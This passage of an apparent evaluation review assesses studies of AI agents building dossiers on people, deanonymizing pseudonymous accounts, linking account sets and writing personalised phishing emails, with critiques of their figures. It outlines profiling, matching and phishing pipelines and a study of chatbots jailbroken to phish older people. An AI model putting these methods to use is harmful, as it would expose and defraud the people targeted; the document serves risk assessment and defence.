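| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
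| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

Kim and colleagues also report that Claude collected an average of 535.6 items for each of the five types of information in the table, or nearly 2,700 in total.

Search extracts alone worked less well, especially for phone numbers and offices, because one extract often mixed the details of several professors. Web access did not always produce more correct names, and tools mainly made Claude's list more accurate. Without tools, Claude correctly named 795 professors, more than it did with them, but only 57% of the 1,384 names it listed were correct.

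The models then had to find the students of 50 of the professors. Students publish less about themselves, and only the agents that could open pages did this task well. Claude's precision and recall on students' names were both above 90%, even though it found no student list for one professor in ten. It tended to stop when no link was clearly labelled, whereas GPT-4o kept exploring.

The 95.9% in the table appears in the paper's summary as precision, but it doesn't measure how often the agent was right. For every detail except the names, Kim and colleagues asked five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched information online. If the attempts were independent, an agent that was right only 47% of the time would reach 95.9% on this measure:

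$$1 - (1 - 0.47)^5 \approx 0.96$$

In practice an agent is likely to repeat its mistakes, so its real accuracy was probably well above 47%. But an attacker who gets five different phone numbers has no annotator to identify the correct one.

Kim and colleagues report a cost of 2.2 cents and a time of nine seconds per person, but they measured these on the version that read only search extracts, not the one that produced the results in the table. They also did not compare the agent with a human or conventional software. Because university departments publish professors' contact details for people to find, collecting them is weak evidence that an agent can assemble scattered facts about a private person.

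Kim and colleagues tested two uses of such information. In one, the agents wrote social media posts in the name of 50 professors. Three language models judged whether the professor had written each post, and they agreed with human reviewers about nine times in ten. For a post recommending AI research, they accepted 93.9% of GPT-4o's attempts when it could open web pages and 75.5% when it had no tools. For a post claiming that language models are highly secure against misuse, which a professor is less likely to write, the figures were 73.5% and 40.8%. The researchers had no real posts on these subjects to compare with the fakes.

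The other use was phishing. The models received only a person's email address and wrote messages for that person. Sixty people from 25 organisations each read seven emails written for them and said in a survey what they would do. With web search, 16 of the 60 said they would click the link in Claude's general-purpose email, compared with 13 without search. For GPT-4o the numbers were 12 and 6. In response to the most successful email, which Claude wrote as if from a different organisation, 28 people (46.67%) said they would click. The paper's summary wrongly calls this share an increase in the click rate. The study included no genuine emails and none written by people.

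In the survey, at most 12.1% of the academics said that an email's information about them was inaccurate, but up to 40.7% of people with other jobs said that none of the information matched them, even when the model had searched the web. A model that accurately researches professors may therefore do badly on people whose employers don't give them a web page.

### From single facts to combinations

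Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, looked for facts that are harder to find than an office number. They divide personal information into three levels by how much work it takes to discover. Direct information, such as an email address, turns up in an ordinary search. Inferred information is implied by a single source, as when a blog post about a commute reveals the writer's city. An agent can get aggregated information only by combining several sources. For example, the places and dates of many harmless posts can reveal where someone spends each weekend. The 60 people surveyed found aggregated information the most invasive.

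The agent starts with a name and an affiliation. In each round it uses what it has learned to choose new searches, discards results that seem irrelevant and compares new evidence with the profile so far. It can add a fact, replace an outdated one or delete one that the evidence contradicts. In the first trial, the agent profiled 30 consenting authors from a computer science conference, and annotators checked the results. In the second, it profiled 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves.

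| Who did the research | Subjects | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conference authors | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | Conference authors | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Conference authors | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| People | Conference authors | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Varied volunteers | 67.8 | 92.3% | 6 minutes |

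With Gemini, the agent found about 89 correct facts per person, compared with 15 for the paper's human "experts", who were three computer science PhD students spending less than 20 minutes on each target. A professional investigator with four hours and paid databases would be a much stronger baseline. Counting facts also favours the agent, because much of what is online about an academic is a list of achievements that would be of little use in a call to a bank. Achievements and online accounts were the most common kinds of fact the agent found.

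The paper's headline result is over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. The cost figure comes from the Gemini run, which took 21 minutes, while the runs that met both the accuracy and time figures used other models. Still, $3 is much less than the $16 in Paleka and colleagues' test, though the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues' agent could report whatever it found, which is closer to the situation of a pretexter who can build a story around any true detail. Paleka and colleagues' agent had to answer specific questions that someone else had chosen, which is closer to the situation of a pretexter who needs a particular security answer.

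Chen and colleagues' data all came from publicly accessible pages, so an agent can collect dozens of correct facts about a volunteer without stolen records.

Participants also compared job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles without knowing which profile each was based on. They preferred the ones based on the agent's profile to those based on less research in 70% to 97% of comparisons. More research evidently makes tailored content more appealing, though this test did not involve impersonation.

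GPT-4.1's measured accuracy varied between tests and between categories of fact. It scored 79.2% when annotators checked its facts about conference authors but 92.3% when volunteers checked facts about themselves. The volunteers may have confirmed true statements that an outsider could not verify, or they may have been more lenient. Among the conference authors, accuracy ranged from 21% for one category of fact to 100% for others. An assessor who knows only the average could badly misjudge accuracy for the category that a particular fraud depends on.

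GPT-4.1's sources were also worse for the volunteers. Only 70% of the web addresses it collected for them were valid and about the right person, compared with nearly all of those for the conference authors. Researchers have publications and university pages that clearly identify them, which many other people lack.

### Wrong people, old facts and confident guesses

Mixing up two people is the most damaging error in a dossier because it carries over into later entries. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), which tested an agent that compiles dossiers on researchers, explains that choosing the wrong profile page corrupts every publication, grant and summary that follows. It adds that profile pages are the easiest thing to verify, since a reviewer can recognise the right one at a glance. An assessor should therefore check which person each source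 describes before checking individual facts.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose two agents both have a precision of 95%. The first gets one fact in 20 wrong, with the errors spread evenly across its dossiers. The second gets everything right in 19 of every 20 dossiers and writes the other about the wrong person. A pretexter who uses five facts has a 77% chance of telling an error-free story with the first agent and a 95% chance with the second. The second agent also exposes a stranger who shares the target's name. Assessors can tell the two agents apart only if they separately report the share of dossiers that are about the wrong person.

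The existing tests probably make such errors look rarer than they would be in a search from a name alone. Paleka and colleagues gave their agent information to separate the volunteer from namesakes, Chen and colleagues supplied an affiliation, and Kim and colleagues began with universities. A leaked record may give an attacker an equally useful detail, such as an email address or birth date, and this may be one of the main benefits of leaked data to an agent. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested a different problem, finding the owner of a pseudonymous account.

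An assessor can check for errors of identity by including people with common names and people with almost no online presence. The dossier on someone with almost no online presence should be nearly empty, so a long one suggests that the agent has included details about someone else. The assessor can also ask for the chain of evidence connecting each account to the target. A link from the person's own website is much stronger evidence than a matching name and town. Contradictions, such as two full-time jobs in distant cities in the same month, also suggest that the agent has confused two people.

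In one of Paleka and colleagues' dossiers, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. The page probably had the right surname and friends, so checking those would not have exposed the mistake. The volunteer could see it immediately, which is a good reason to have subjects check their own dossiers.

Outdated facts are harder to spot because they were once true. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched information online, so an old phone number on an old page would have passed. Assessors can avoid this by recording the date of each source and asking the subject whether each fact is true now, used to be true or was never true. They should count facts that used to be true separately, because their importance depends on how they are misused. A former address sends a stalker to the wrong house, but a fraudster can use it when a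 bank asks where the customer used to live.

Some agents fill gaps in a dossier with confident guesses. An agent may also treat its failure to find a record of an award as proof that the person never received it. A long, fluent dossier makes such claims more believable, because the reader has just seen dozens of true ones. Assessors should therefore check a random sample of claims, not just those that look odd. Estimating an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 claims, or more if the errors cluster in a few dossiers. Checking is slow enough that Chen and colleagues limited the trial to 30 people, which still meant checking about 8,000 facts for a single tool.

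A scoring rule that counts only correct answers can also encourage guessing. Under that rule, an agent that gets 69 of 88 questions right and 19 wrong beats one that gets 60 right and 2 wrong and leaves 26 blank. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second agent wins by 58 to 50, and it would probably be more useful to a pretexter who can't check the answers. Some questions should have no answer, such as the name of an only child's brother. Assessors can also make the agent state how sure it is of each claim, then check whether about 90% of the claims it marks as 90% certain are true. Agreement between sources is a poor substitute for this check, since two people-search sites may have bought the same incorrect record from the same broker.

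Facts that an agent misses are the hardest to count. The evaluation of researchers' dossiers measured recall against the combined findings of the agent and human searchers, so a profile that they all missed did not lower any of their recall scores. Volunteers can reduce this problem by listing facts about themselves before the search begins, but they may not know what other people have posted about them, and some of the facts they list may not be online.

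## Testing whether an agent can link accounts and infer unstated facts

The dossier tests began with a name, but leaked data often doesn't include one. A record from a breached forum may contain only a username, an old email address and some posts. To use the record, a pretexter has to work out whose it is or link it to another account that shows a name.

A text search can connect two files that contain the same email address. Language models matter more when the files share no identifier, because the link then depends on facts the person never stated outright. In one dossier, for example, Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred the volunteer's home address from an email domain that contained an abbreviated street name and the house number.

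### Inferring facts from pseudonymous posts

Attribute inference means working out personal facts from text that doesn't state them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) began the work with language models by showing that a model could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online posts with high accuracy. A skilled investigator could have picked up the same clues, but hiring one would have cost much more.

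Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to whole posting histories. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents. One plans, one fetches posts, one infers facts and one removes duplicates and contradictions. The system can use slight clues, such as inferring something about a user's height from a worry about fitting into a small sports car.

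Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users and got an average of 86 facts about each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was over 98% of the sample. But they didn't know who the users were, so they could check only whether the posts supported each fact, not whether a user had lied about their age, for example.

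A stricter test used the Twitter accounts of 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students, and checked the inferred facts against their home pages and professional profiles. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler got 88% of the facts about the researchers and 90% of those about the students right. It also did better than Staab and colleagues' method on 300 fictional users. Again with GPT-4, it got 95.4% of occupations right, compared with 73.9% for their method, and 75.6% of incomes, compared with 66.7%.

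The system profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds for $0.59. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would take an hour and cost $30. The comparison is rough because the researchers did the human profiling themselves, assumed the hourly rate and did not report how accurate the human profiles were. The Twitter users also had an average of only 123 short posts each. The average Reddit history contained about 14 times as much text, so it would cost more to process.

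A detailed profile still has to be matched to a name. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users who looked easiest to identify and searched LinkedIn by hand for people who fitted the inferred facts. They narrowed each user down to five or fewer profiles. For one user, only one profile matched on location, occupation, education and gender, but the researchers couldn't confirm it was the right one. In a separate test on randomly chosen users, the number of matching profiles fell from 88 for people with fewer than 300 comments to 10 for people with more than 800. Users who revealed sensitive information tended to reveal less about their identity, so the most useful material for a pretext may be the hardest to link to a name.

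### Finding the person on the open web

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. To get test accounts whose owners they knew, they started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, then removed names, handles, personal web addresses and anything else that directly identified the person, but left details such as employers, universities and interests.

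An agent with web search received each summary and had to name the person or decline to answer. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. Among 36 people who had discussed software careers, it named nine correctly and one incorrectly. Lermen and colleagues think the career posts were too generic to identify many people once the direct identifiers were removed.

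Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people whose identities they did not know. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent worked on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, and it named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Nine is 27% of the interviews attempted, or 7% of all 125. The researchers had no list of participants to check the names against, so they could not be certain of any of the nine.

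In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched the full collection of 1,250 interviews, most of them with people outside science. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. 43 interviews (3.4%) met that standard, though some of these matches may be wrong because an agent can repeat the same mistake across runs. The model was small, so a stronger agent might find more matches.

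To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit. The five best setups named 47% to 48% of them. Averaged over all the setups, agents confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. When the right person appeared in the search results, the agent identified them 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page.

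The agents' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to accuracy. In the six strongest setups, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the agent marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the bad guesses without checking them.

Some models can identify people without searching. Three models with freely downloadable weights named 15% to 28% of Wen and Li's interviewees using only what they had learned in training. According to *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55.4% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been published, and the model had neither web access nor a list of candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22.3%. However, reviewers publish papers under their own names on the subjects they review, and a model is unlikely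 to recognise someone who has published nothing.

### Matching two sets of accounts

Someone with a leaked user list and a set of named profiles has the narrower task of finding the people who appear in both. Lermen and colleagues tested this too. A model summarises what each account's text reveals about its owner. Software then converts the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the summaries are similar, and uses them to shortlist possible matches. A stronger model compares the shortlisted accounts and chooses one or none. Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen cutoff. Each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking, so model providers may find this use hard to detect.

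Lermen and colleagues ran three versions of the test. In one, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. In the other two, they split each Reddit user's activity in half and tried to match the halves. For comparison, they adapted a method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to identify people in anonymous Netflix film ratings. The method compares lists of attributes and gives rare ones more weight.

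| What the test matched | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit posts in general and specialist film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

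The paper's headline result of up to 68% recall at 90% precision corresponds to the LinkedIn test with a pool of 1,000 candidates. The older method achieved almost no recall at the same precision.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts and each owner has a profile somewhere in the pool. A recall of 68% means 680 correct links. If 90% of all the links made are correct, there are about 756 links, of which about 76 are wrong. The other 244 or so accounts get no link. Nothing marks the wrong links, so an attacker who uses them will approach people with someone else's details.

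A stricter cutoff removes most of these errors and keeps most of the correct links. With 89,000 candidates, moving from 90% to 99% precision would reduce the wrong links per 1,000 accounts from about 60 to 5, and the correct ones from 542 to 451. A fraudster might accept the extra errors if messages are cheap to send, but probably not if each contact costs $40.

In the film test, the share of users the system matched depended heavily on the amount of text. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their activity and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

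The older method scored near zero on free text, but it still works well on tables of ratings, the kind of data it was first used on. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it and two agents could match a few slightly altered film ratings to the right person among 1,000 Netflix users. With eight ratings, the older method succeeded at least 98% of the time and GPT-5 99%. With only two, GPT-5 found 79% of the users, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. Many breach dumps are tables, so a language model may add little when two files share several columns. Lermen and colleagues cite an estimate that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

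### Larger pools and missing matches

Linking accounts gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because more of them resemble the target. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 90% with 10 candidates to 68% with 1,000 and 55% with 89,000. The system kept its precision by declining to answer more often. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowered recall by about nine percentage points on average. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but Lermen and colleagues did not test pools that large.

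All these figures assume that every person has a match to find. In practice, most customers in a shop's breach dump have probably never posted on the forum that an attacker is searching. Let *π* be the share of people who do have a match and *R* the recall. Let *M* be the share of those people for whom the system picks the wrong account, and *F* the share of people without a match for whom it picks any account at all. Then

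$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the example of 1,000 accounts, *R* is 68% and *M* is 7.6%. If we add 9,000 people who have no match and the system wrongly links 5% of them, that adds 450 wrong links to the existing 76, and precision drops from 90% to 56%. If we add 99,000 such people instead, precision drops to 12%.

An attacker can respond by raising the cutoff. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Their test was too small to support that estimate. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly link only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the researchers tested it on about 5,000 of them. It must have made no false links among those 5,000 at the cutoff they used, but a system with a true error rate as high as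 0.06% could do the same by luck. At that rate, only about 1.5% of its links would be correct.

An attacker who already has reason to think a match exists avoids much of this problem. For instance, someone whose leaked record comes from a small professional association very likely has a professional profile.

### Whether the test subjects were too easy to find

Researchers usually know the right answer because the person disclosed it somewhere. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' online summary objected that these people aren't trying to stay anonymous, so they will be less careful about what they share. Another reader replied that the redacted interviews were the closest to a proper test. The much lower success rates on real interviews suggest that the objection has some merit.

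Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, but argue that the rate of false matches should still carry over to real attacks, since a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about average accounts. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the system still made 76 wrong links per 1,000 accounts but only 100 correct ones, 57% of its links would be correct. Getting back to 90% would require a higher cutoff, which would further reduce the number of correct links.

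Being careful with personal data may not protect people as much as they expect. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had more than 250 people use a simulated social network and offered them a report of what a language model had inferred about them. The inferences were often accurate, even though many participants described themselves as protective of their data. But the participants judged the accuracy themselves, and guessing someone's traits is much easier than finding their name.

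The objection matters more for whistleblowers than for most victims of pretexting. Like the test subjects, someone who signs up to a shop or a hobby forum usually isn't hiding, and may use the same username for years. The larger difference is probably that most victims have written much less than the test subjects. Both Du and colleagues' LinkedIn searches and the film test suggest that writing less protects people considerably.

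### How close the tests come to leaked data

None of these linking studies used a real breach dump or stealer log. Paleka and colleagues' agent could search past leaks, but it started from a named person.

The nearest substitute is a set of search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues selected 40 long histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, after excluding those in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers found public evidence to support ten of them. Because the sample was chosen to be promising, the result doesn't give a rate for search histories in general. The searches were also 20 years old, from a time when many of the people had less of a presence online.

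These histories contained searches about illness, debt, legal disputes and family crises. Once an agent links a history to a name, a pretexter can use these unusually private details. A stealer log can contain similar browsing data, and linking it to a person may require no inference, because people often log in with an email address that includes their name.

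## Testing whether researched messages convince people

A dossier helps a pretexter only if its facts make a false story easier to believe. Some researchers have tested this by sending emails to real inboxes and counting the clicks. Others, such as Kim and colleagues in their survey of 60 people, showed participants emails and asked how they would react.

### A trial on 7,700 university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, on the 7,741 employees of a German university. The trial was part of the university's compulsory security training. A week beforehand, staff were told to expect phishing tests and to delete anything suspicious.

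The researchers' software started with only a work email address. It searched the web for the address and read the first five pages it found. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware then picked out facts about the person, wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email.

The search found public information about 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 got an email that the models had personalised. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The other 600, and all 3,731 people for whom the search found no public information, got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

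| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with public information | Personalised by models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Staff with public information | Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Staff with public information | Generic | 547 | 5.9% |
| Staff without public information | Generic | 3,106 | 3.6% |

The paper's headline figures are 10.0% for the models' emails and 3.9% for all the generic ones. The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, while the 3.9% and the rates in the table are shares of the emails delivered.

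Czybik and colleagues also report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. This ratio compares all the personalised emails (354 clicks from 3,276 emails), including those written by a person, with all the generic ones (144 from 3,653). But 85% of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked less often. A fairer comparison includes only people with public information, because the researchers randomly chose which of them got a generic email. In this group, people clicked on the models' emails 1.8 times as often as on the generic ones (95% range: 1.25 to 2.5).

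Even that increase may not come entirely from personal details. Each generic email had one subject for everybody, a password notice in one case and a staff survey in the other. The personalised emails were about topics such as conferences and research projects, which may interest academics more than passwords do.

The trial did not test spam filtering, because the university had put the sending server on its filter's approved list. When the researchers tried the filter separately, it flagged one of 3,949 emails.

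The reported cost of 3 cents per email is about $20 for searches plus $100 for 50 hours of computing, divided by 4,010 emails. The paper's introduction gives a different total of $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each. With either total, a click cost less than 50 cents, not counting the work of building the system.

The human writer's click rate was more than twice that of the models, although with only 99 emails the writer's true rate could be from 17% to 34%. Writing to all 4,010 people by hand would take about 470 hours and produce roughly 960 clicks, compared with 400 for the models. At $2 an hour, the labour would cost about a dollar per click. A fraud gang with cheap workers and a short list of targets might therefore still prefer human writers.

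Czybik and colleagues treat the human rate as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That seems wrong, since a better model could write more convincing messages than one researcher can write in two minutes.

### Why longer profiles did not bring more clicks

One would expect an attacker who knows more about someone to write a more convincing email. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile that the models wrote, and found no such pattern:

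| Length of profile | Clicked personalised email | Clicked generic email | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.2 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.4 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.9 |

For people with long profiles, personalising the email made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to the models writing less focused emails when they had more material, paraphrasing the facts and drifting away from them. They compared the most common words in each profile and email, and found very little overlap for 70% of people with long profiles, 65% of those with short ones and 62% of those in between. The typical share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. These differences fit the researchers' explanation but look too small to account for the halved click rate.

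The readers may also have differed between groups. People with long public profiles are more likely to be senior academics, who probably get unsolicited invitations all the time. All three groups clicked on the generic emails at similar rates, so there is no sign of a difference there. But each rate is based on only 10 or 12 clicks, so people with long profiles could be half as likely to click in general without it showing in the results.

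Wrong facts are another possibility, because the models sometimes blended people with similar names, and a longer profile can contain more of these mistakes. The researchers' measures compare wording, so they can't show how many emails contained an error. Length is also a poor measure of useful knowledge, because a profile can be long and vague.

Whatever the cause, an assessor should not assume that an agent will deceive more people if it collects twice as many facts. The small models in this trial had trouble choosing which facts to use, but stronger models may be much better at it.

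### A smaller trial with a 54% click rate

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues got far higher click rates from 101 people recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) gives the same rates, so these are two reports of one trial.

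The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. For two of the groups, an agent running on GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. In one of those two groups, the researchers could correct the profile or the email before it went out.

| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
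| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The AI's emails clearly did better than the spam. Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that they also matched the experts' emails is much less certain. With groups this small, the experts' true click rate could be anywhere from 27 percentage points lower than the AI's to 28 points higher.

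The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, without researching anyone individually. They chose a subject that would appeal to students and researchers in many fields, and the email did as well as emails about each person's own work. Most of the gap between 12% and 54% may therefore come from picking a subject that suits the audience and writing about it well, which doesn't require a dossier. The participants' comments are some evidence that research helps, since about 40% of those who commented in the AI groups said the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

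A formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference could easily be due to chance, but without those 11 people the experts' click rate would have been 38%.

Heiding and colleagues scored the agent's profiles themselves and rated 88% as accurate and sufficient. Another 8% were about the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% were about someone else. The task was easier than starting from a name alone, because participants had given their affiliation and field when they signed up.

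In their discussion, Heiding and colleagues compare the 88% of profiles that were accurate with a figure of 25% from 2023, but the older figure is the share of emails that needed no changes. For the newer emails, that share was 71%, which is still a large improvement.

### How 10% and 54% can both be right

The two trials differed in almost every respect that might affect a click rate.

| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
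|---|---|---|
| Participants | University employees, who could not opt out | Volunteers, mostly from universities, who got $5 |
| What they expected | Phishing tests | Targeted marketing emails |
| What the software knew at the start | An email address | Also the person's affiliation and field |
| Research | The first five search results | Repeated searches until the agent had enough |
| Models | Small open models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
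| Sender | Invented people at outside organisations | Invented senders, with a prestigious researcher for the experts' email |
| Clicks on generic email | 3.9% | 12% |

Recruitment probably matters a great deal. Someone who has just signed up to receive emails is likely to open them, whereas a list of all staff includes people who are on holiday or hardly use their account, and emails they never open still count as delivered. The warning must have lowered the university's rate too. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them.

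The emails that people wrote help to separate these causes. In one trial 24% of recipients clicked, and in the other 54% did, a factor of 2.2. Because no model helped write these emails, the difference presumably comes from the participants, the warning, the setting and differences between the writers. For the AI's emails the factor is 5.2. Dividing the second factor by the first leaves about 2.3 to attribute to better models and better data. This estimate is rough because the groups were small.

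10% is probably the better starting point for strangers who haven't volunteered, though an attacker wouldn't warn them first. Both trials used models that are now well out of date. Czybik and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and found it wrote better profiles than their local models.

### Details that help and details that backfire

Francia and colleagues varied the amount of detail more carefully in their survey of 180 workers, which produced 1,436 usable ratings. The workers rated emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone to a named coworker and a shared project. On average, each extra level raised an email's convincingness rating by 2.40 points out of 100 and the odds that a worker intended to click by 28%. Odds are the chance of intending to click divided by the chance of not intending to, so a 28% increase would turn a 32% chance into about 38%.

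The increase was uneven, however. The share of responses in which people said they would click went from 31.9% at the lowest level to 36.4%, 36.3% and then 43.0% at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest.

A real coworker's name may persuade people more than several facts about their job, which could explain the jump at the highest level of detail. Of the 358 emails at that level, 300 came from an invented person who mentioned the recipient's real coworker, and people said they would click on 47.3% of those. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58, lower than for emails that named just the workplace. The model chose the senders, so the two sets of emails may have differed in other ways.

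A coworker's name and a shared project are also harder for an agent to find than a job title. In this survey, participants supplied the details themselves, so the model started with correct information. An agent would have to find out who works with whom, and would sometimes be wrong.

Even with accurate facts, the model lacked information about how people in a particular office communicate. Of 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, for example because a colleague would normally have called or used a chat program. Requests to do something, such as confirm a password, also drew mostly negative comments.

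More detail also changed how people rejected an email. Among those who would not click, the share who would report it fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people do the same at work, a security team would get less warning of a well-researched attack.

*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's 2026 master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, measured the effect of mistakes on real clicks. An automated system started from an email address, looked for the person's social media accounts and wrote an email on a subject that seemed to interest them. Eight of 28 people clicked on these emails, compared with one of 28 assigned a generic email, though one of the generic emails bounced. The groups aren't properly comparable, because the first were volunteers from cybersecurity and machine learning courses and the second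 came from a university mailing list. The generic emails also went out about three weeks later.

The differences within the personalised group are more informative. Seven of the 14 people whose email had a relevant subject clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose subject was generic or wrong. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. None of the five people the system called by the wrong name clicked, but that would happen about 16% of the time even if names made no difference. Two people wrote back to point out mistakes.

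In a separate test, Maroni found that the writing was usually fine, but that many such mistakes began when the system read about the wrong person, a problem that also causes errors in dossiers. The subject it chose fitted the profile it had found in 85.5% of cases, but fitted the actual person in only 50.5%.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had language models write deceptive emails based on people's public Instagram posts. They asked other people to judge the emails instead of sending them to the targets. Of 70 participants, half saw three of these emails and half saw three real phishing emails, and everyone also saw two harmless work emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average suspicion was 2.75 for the models' emails and 4.44 for the real phishing. The group that saw the models' emails found the harmless ones slightly more suspicious, rating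 them 3.11 on average.

This shows that models can write phishing that looks ordinary. But the readers didn't know the people in the posts, so they couldn't notice a wrong detail. The study also compared the models' emails with criminals' emails, so it can't separate the benefit of the Instagram data from the benefit of fluent text. A third set of emails, written by the same models without the posts, would have separated the two. Still, among the models' emails, those that seemed more personal tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49).

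### Older people

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two California organisations, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%, 95% range 6% to 18%) clicked on a link. Measured against the 268 emails sent, the rate was 4.5%.

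The emails came from templates that chatbots had written for older people in general. Nobody researched the recipients, so the trial is evidence about how well chatbots write, not about whether dossiers make emails more convincing. It had no younger participants and no emails written by people, so it can't show whether older people are easier to deceive or whether the chatbots did better than a human fraudster would have.

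Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails by Meta's model, three on Grok's and one on Claude's. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models because the trial used only nine different emails, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025), and five of them got all the clicks. With one or two emails per model, a popular subject could account for the whole difference.

Heiding and Lermen think the 11% may be too low, because the volunteers knew about the study and got several emails within a few days. But people who join a study about emails may be more willing than most people to open one.

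### Leaked data, conversations and phone calls

None of these trials used leaked data; the personal details came from public pages or from the participants themselves. The click rates are therefore limited evidence about pretexting with leaked data, because a detail that people expect only a company to know, such as a recent order, could be much more persuasive than a researcher's publicly listed field. A leaked detail could also backfire if the leak is old and the account has been closed.

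Researchers could test this without stolen records. They could give volunteers accounts with an invented company, let them use the accounts for a few weeks, and then send some of them a message that mentions details from their account. Others would get the same message without those details. Comparing how often each group was convinced would show how much the details help.

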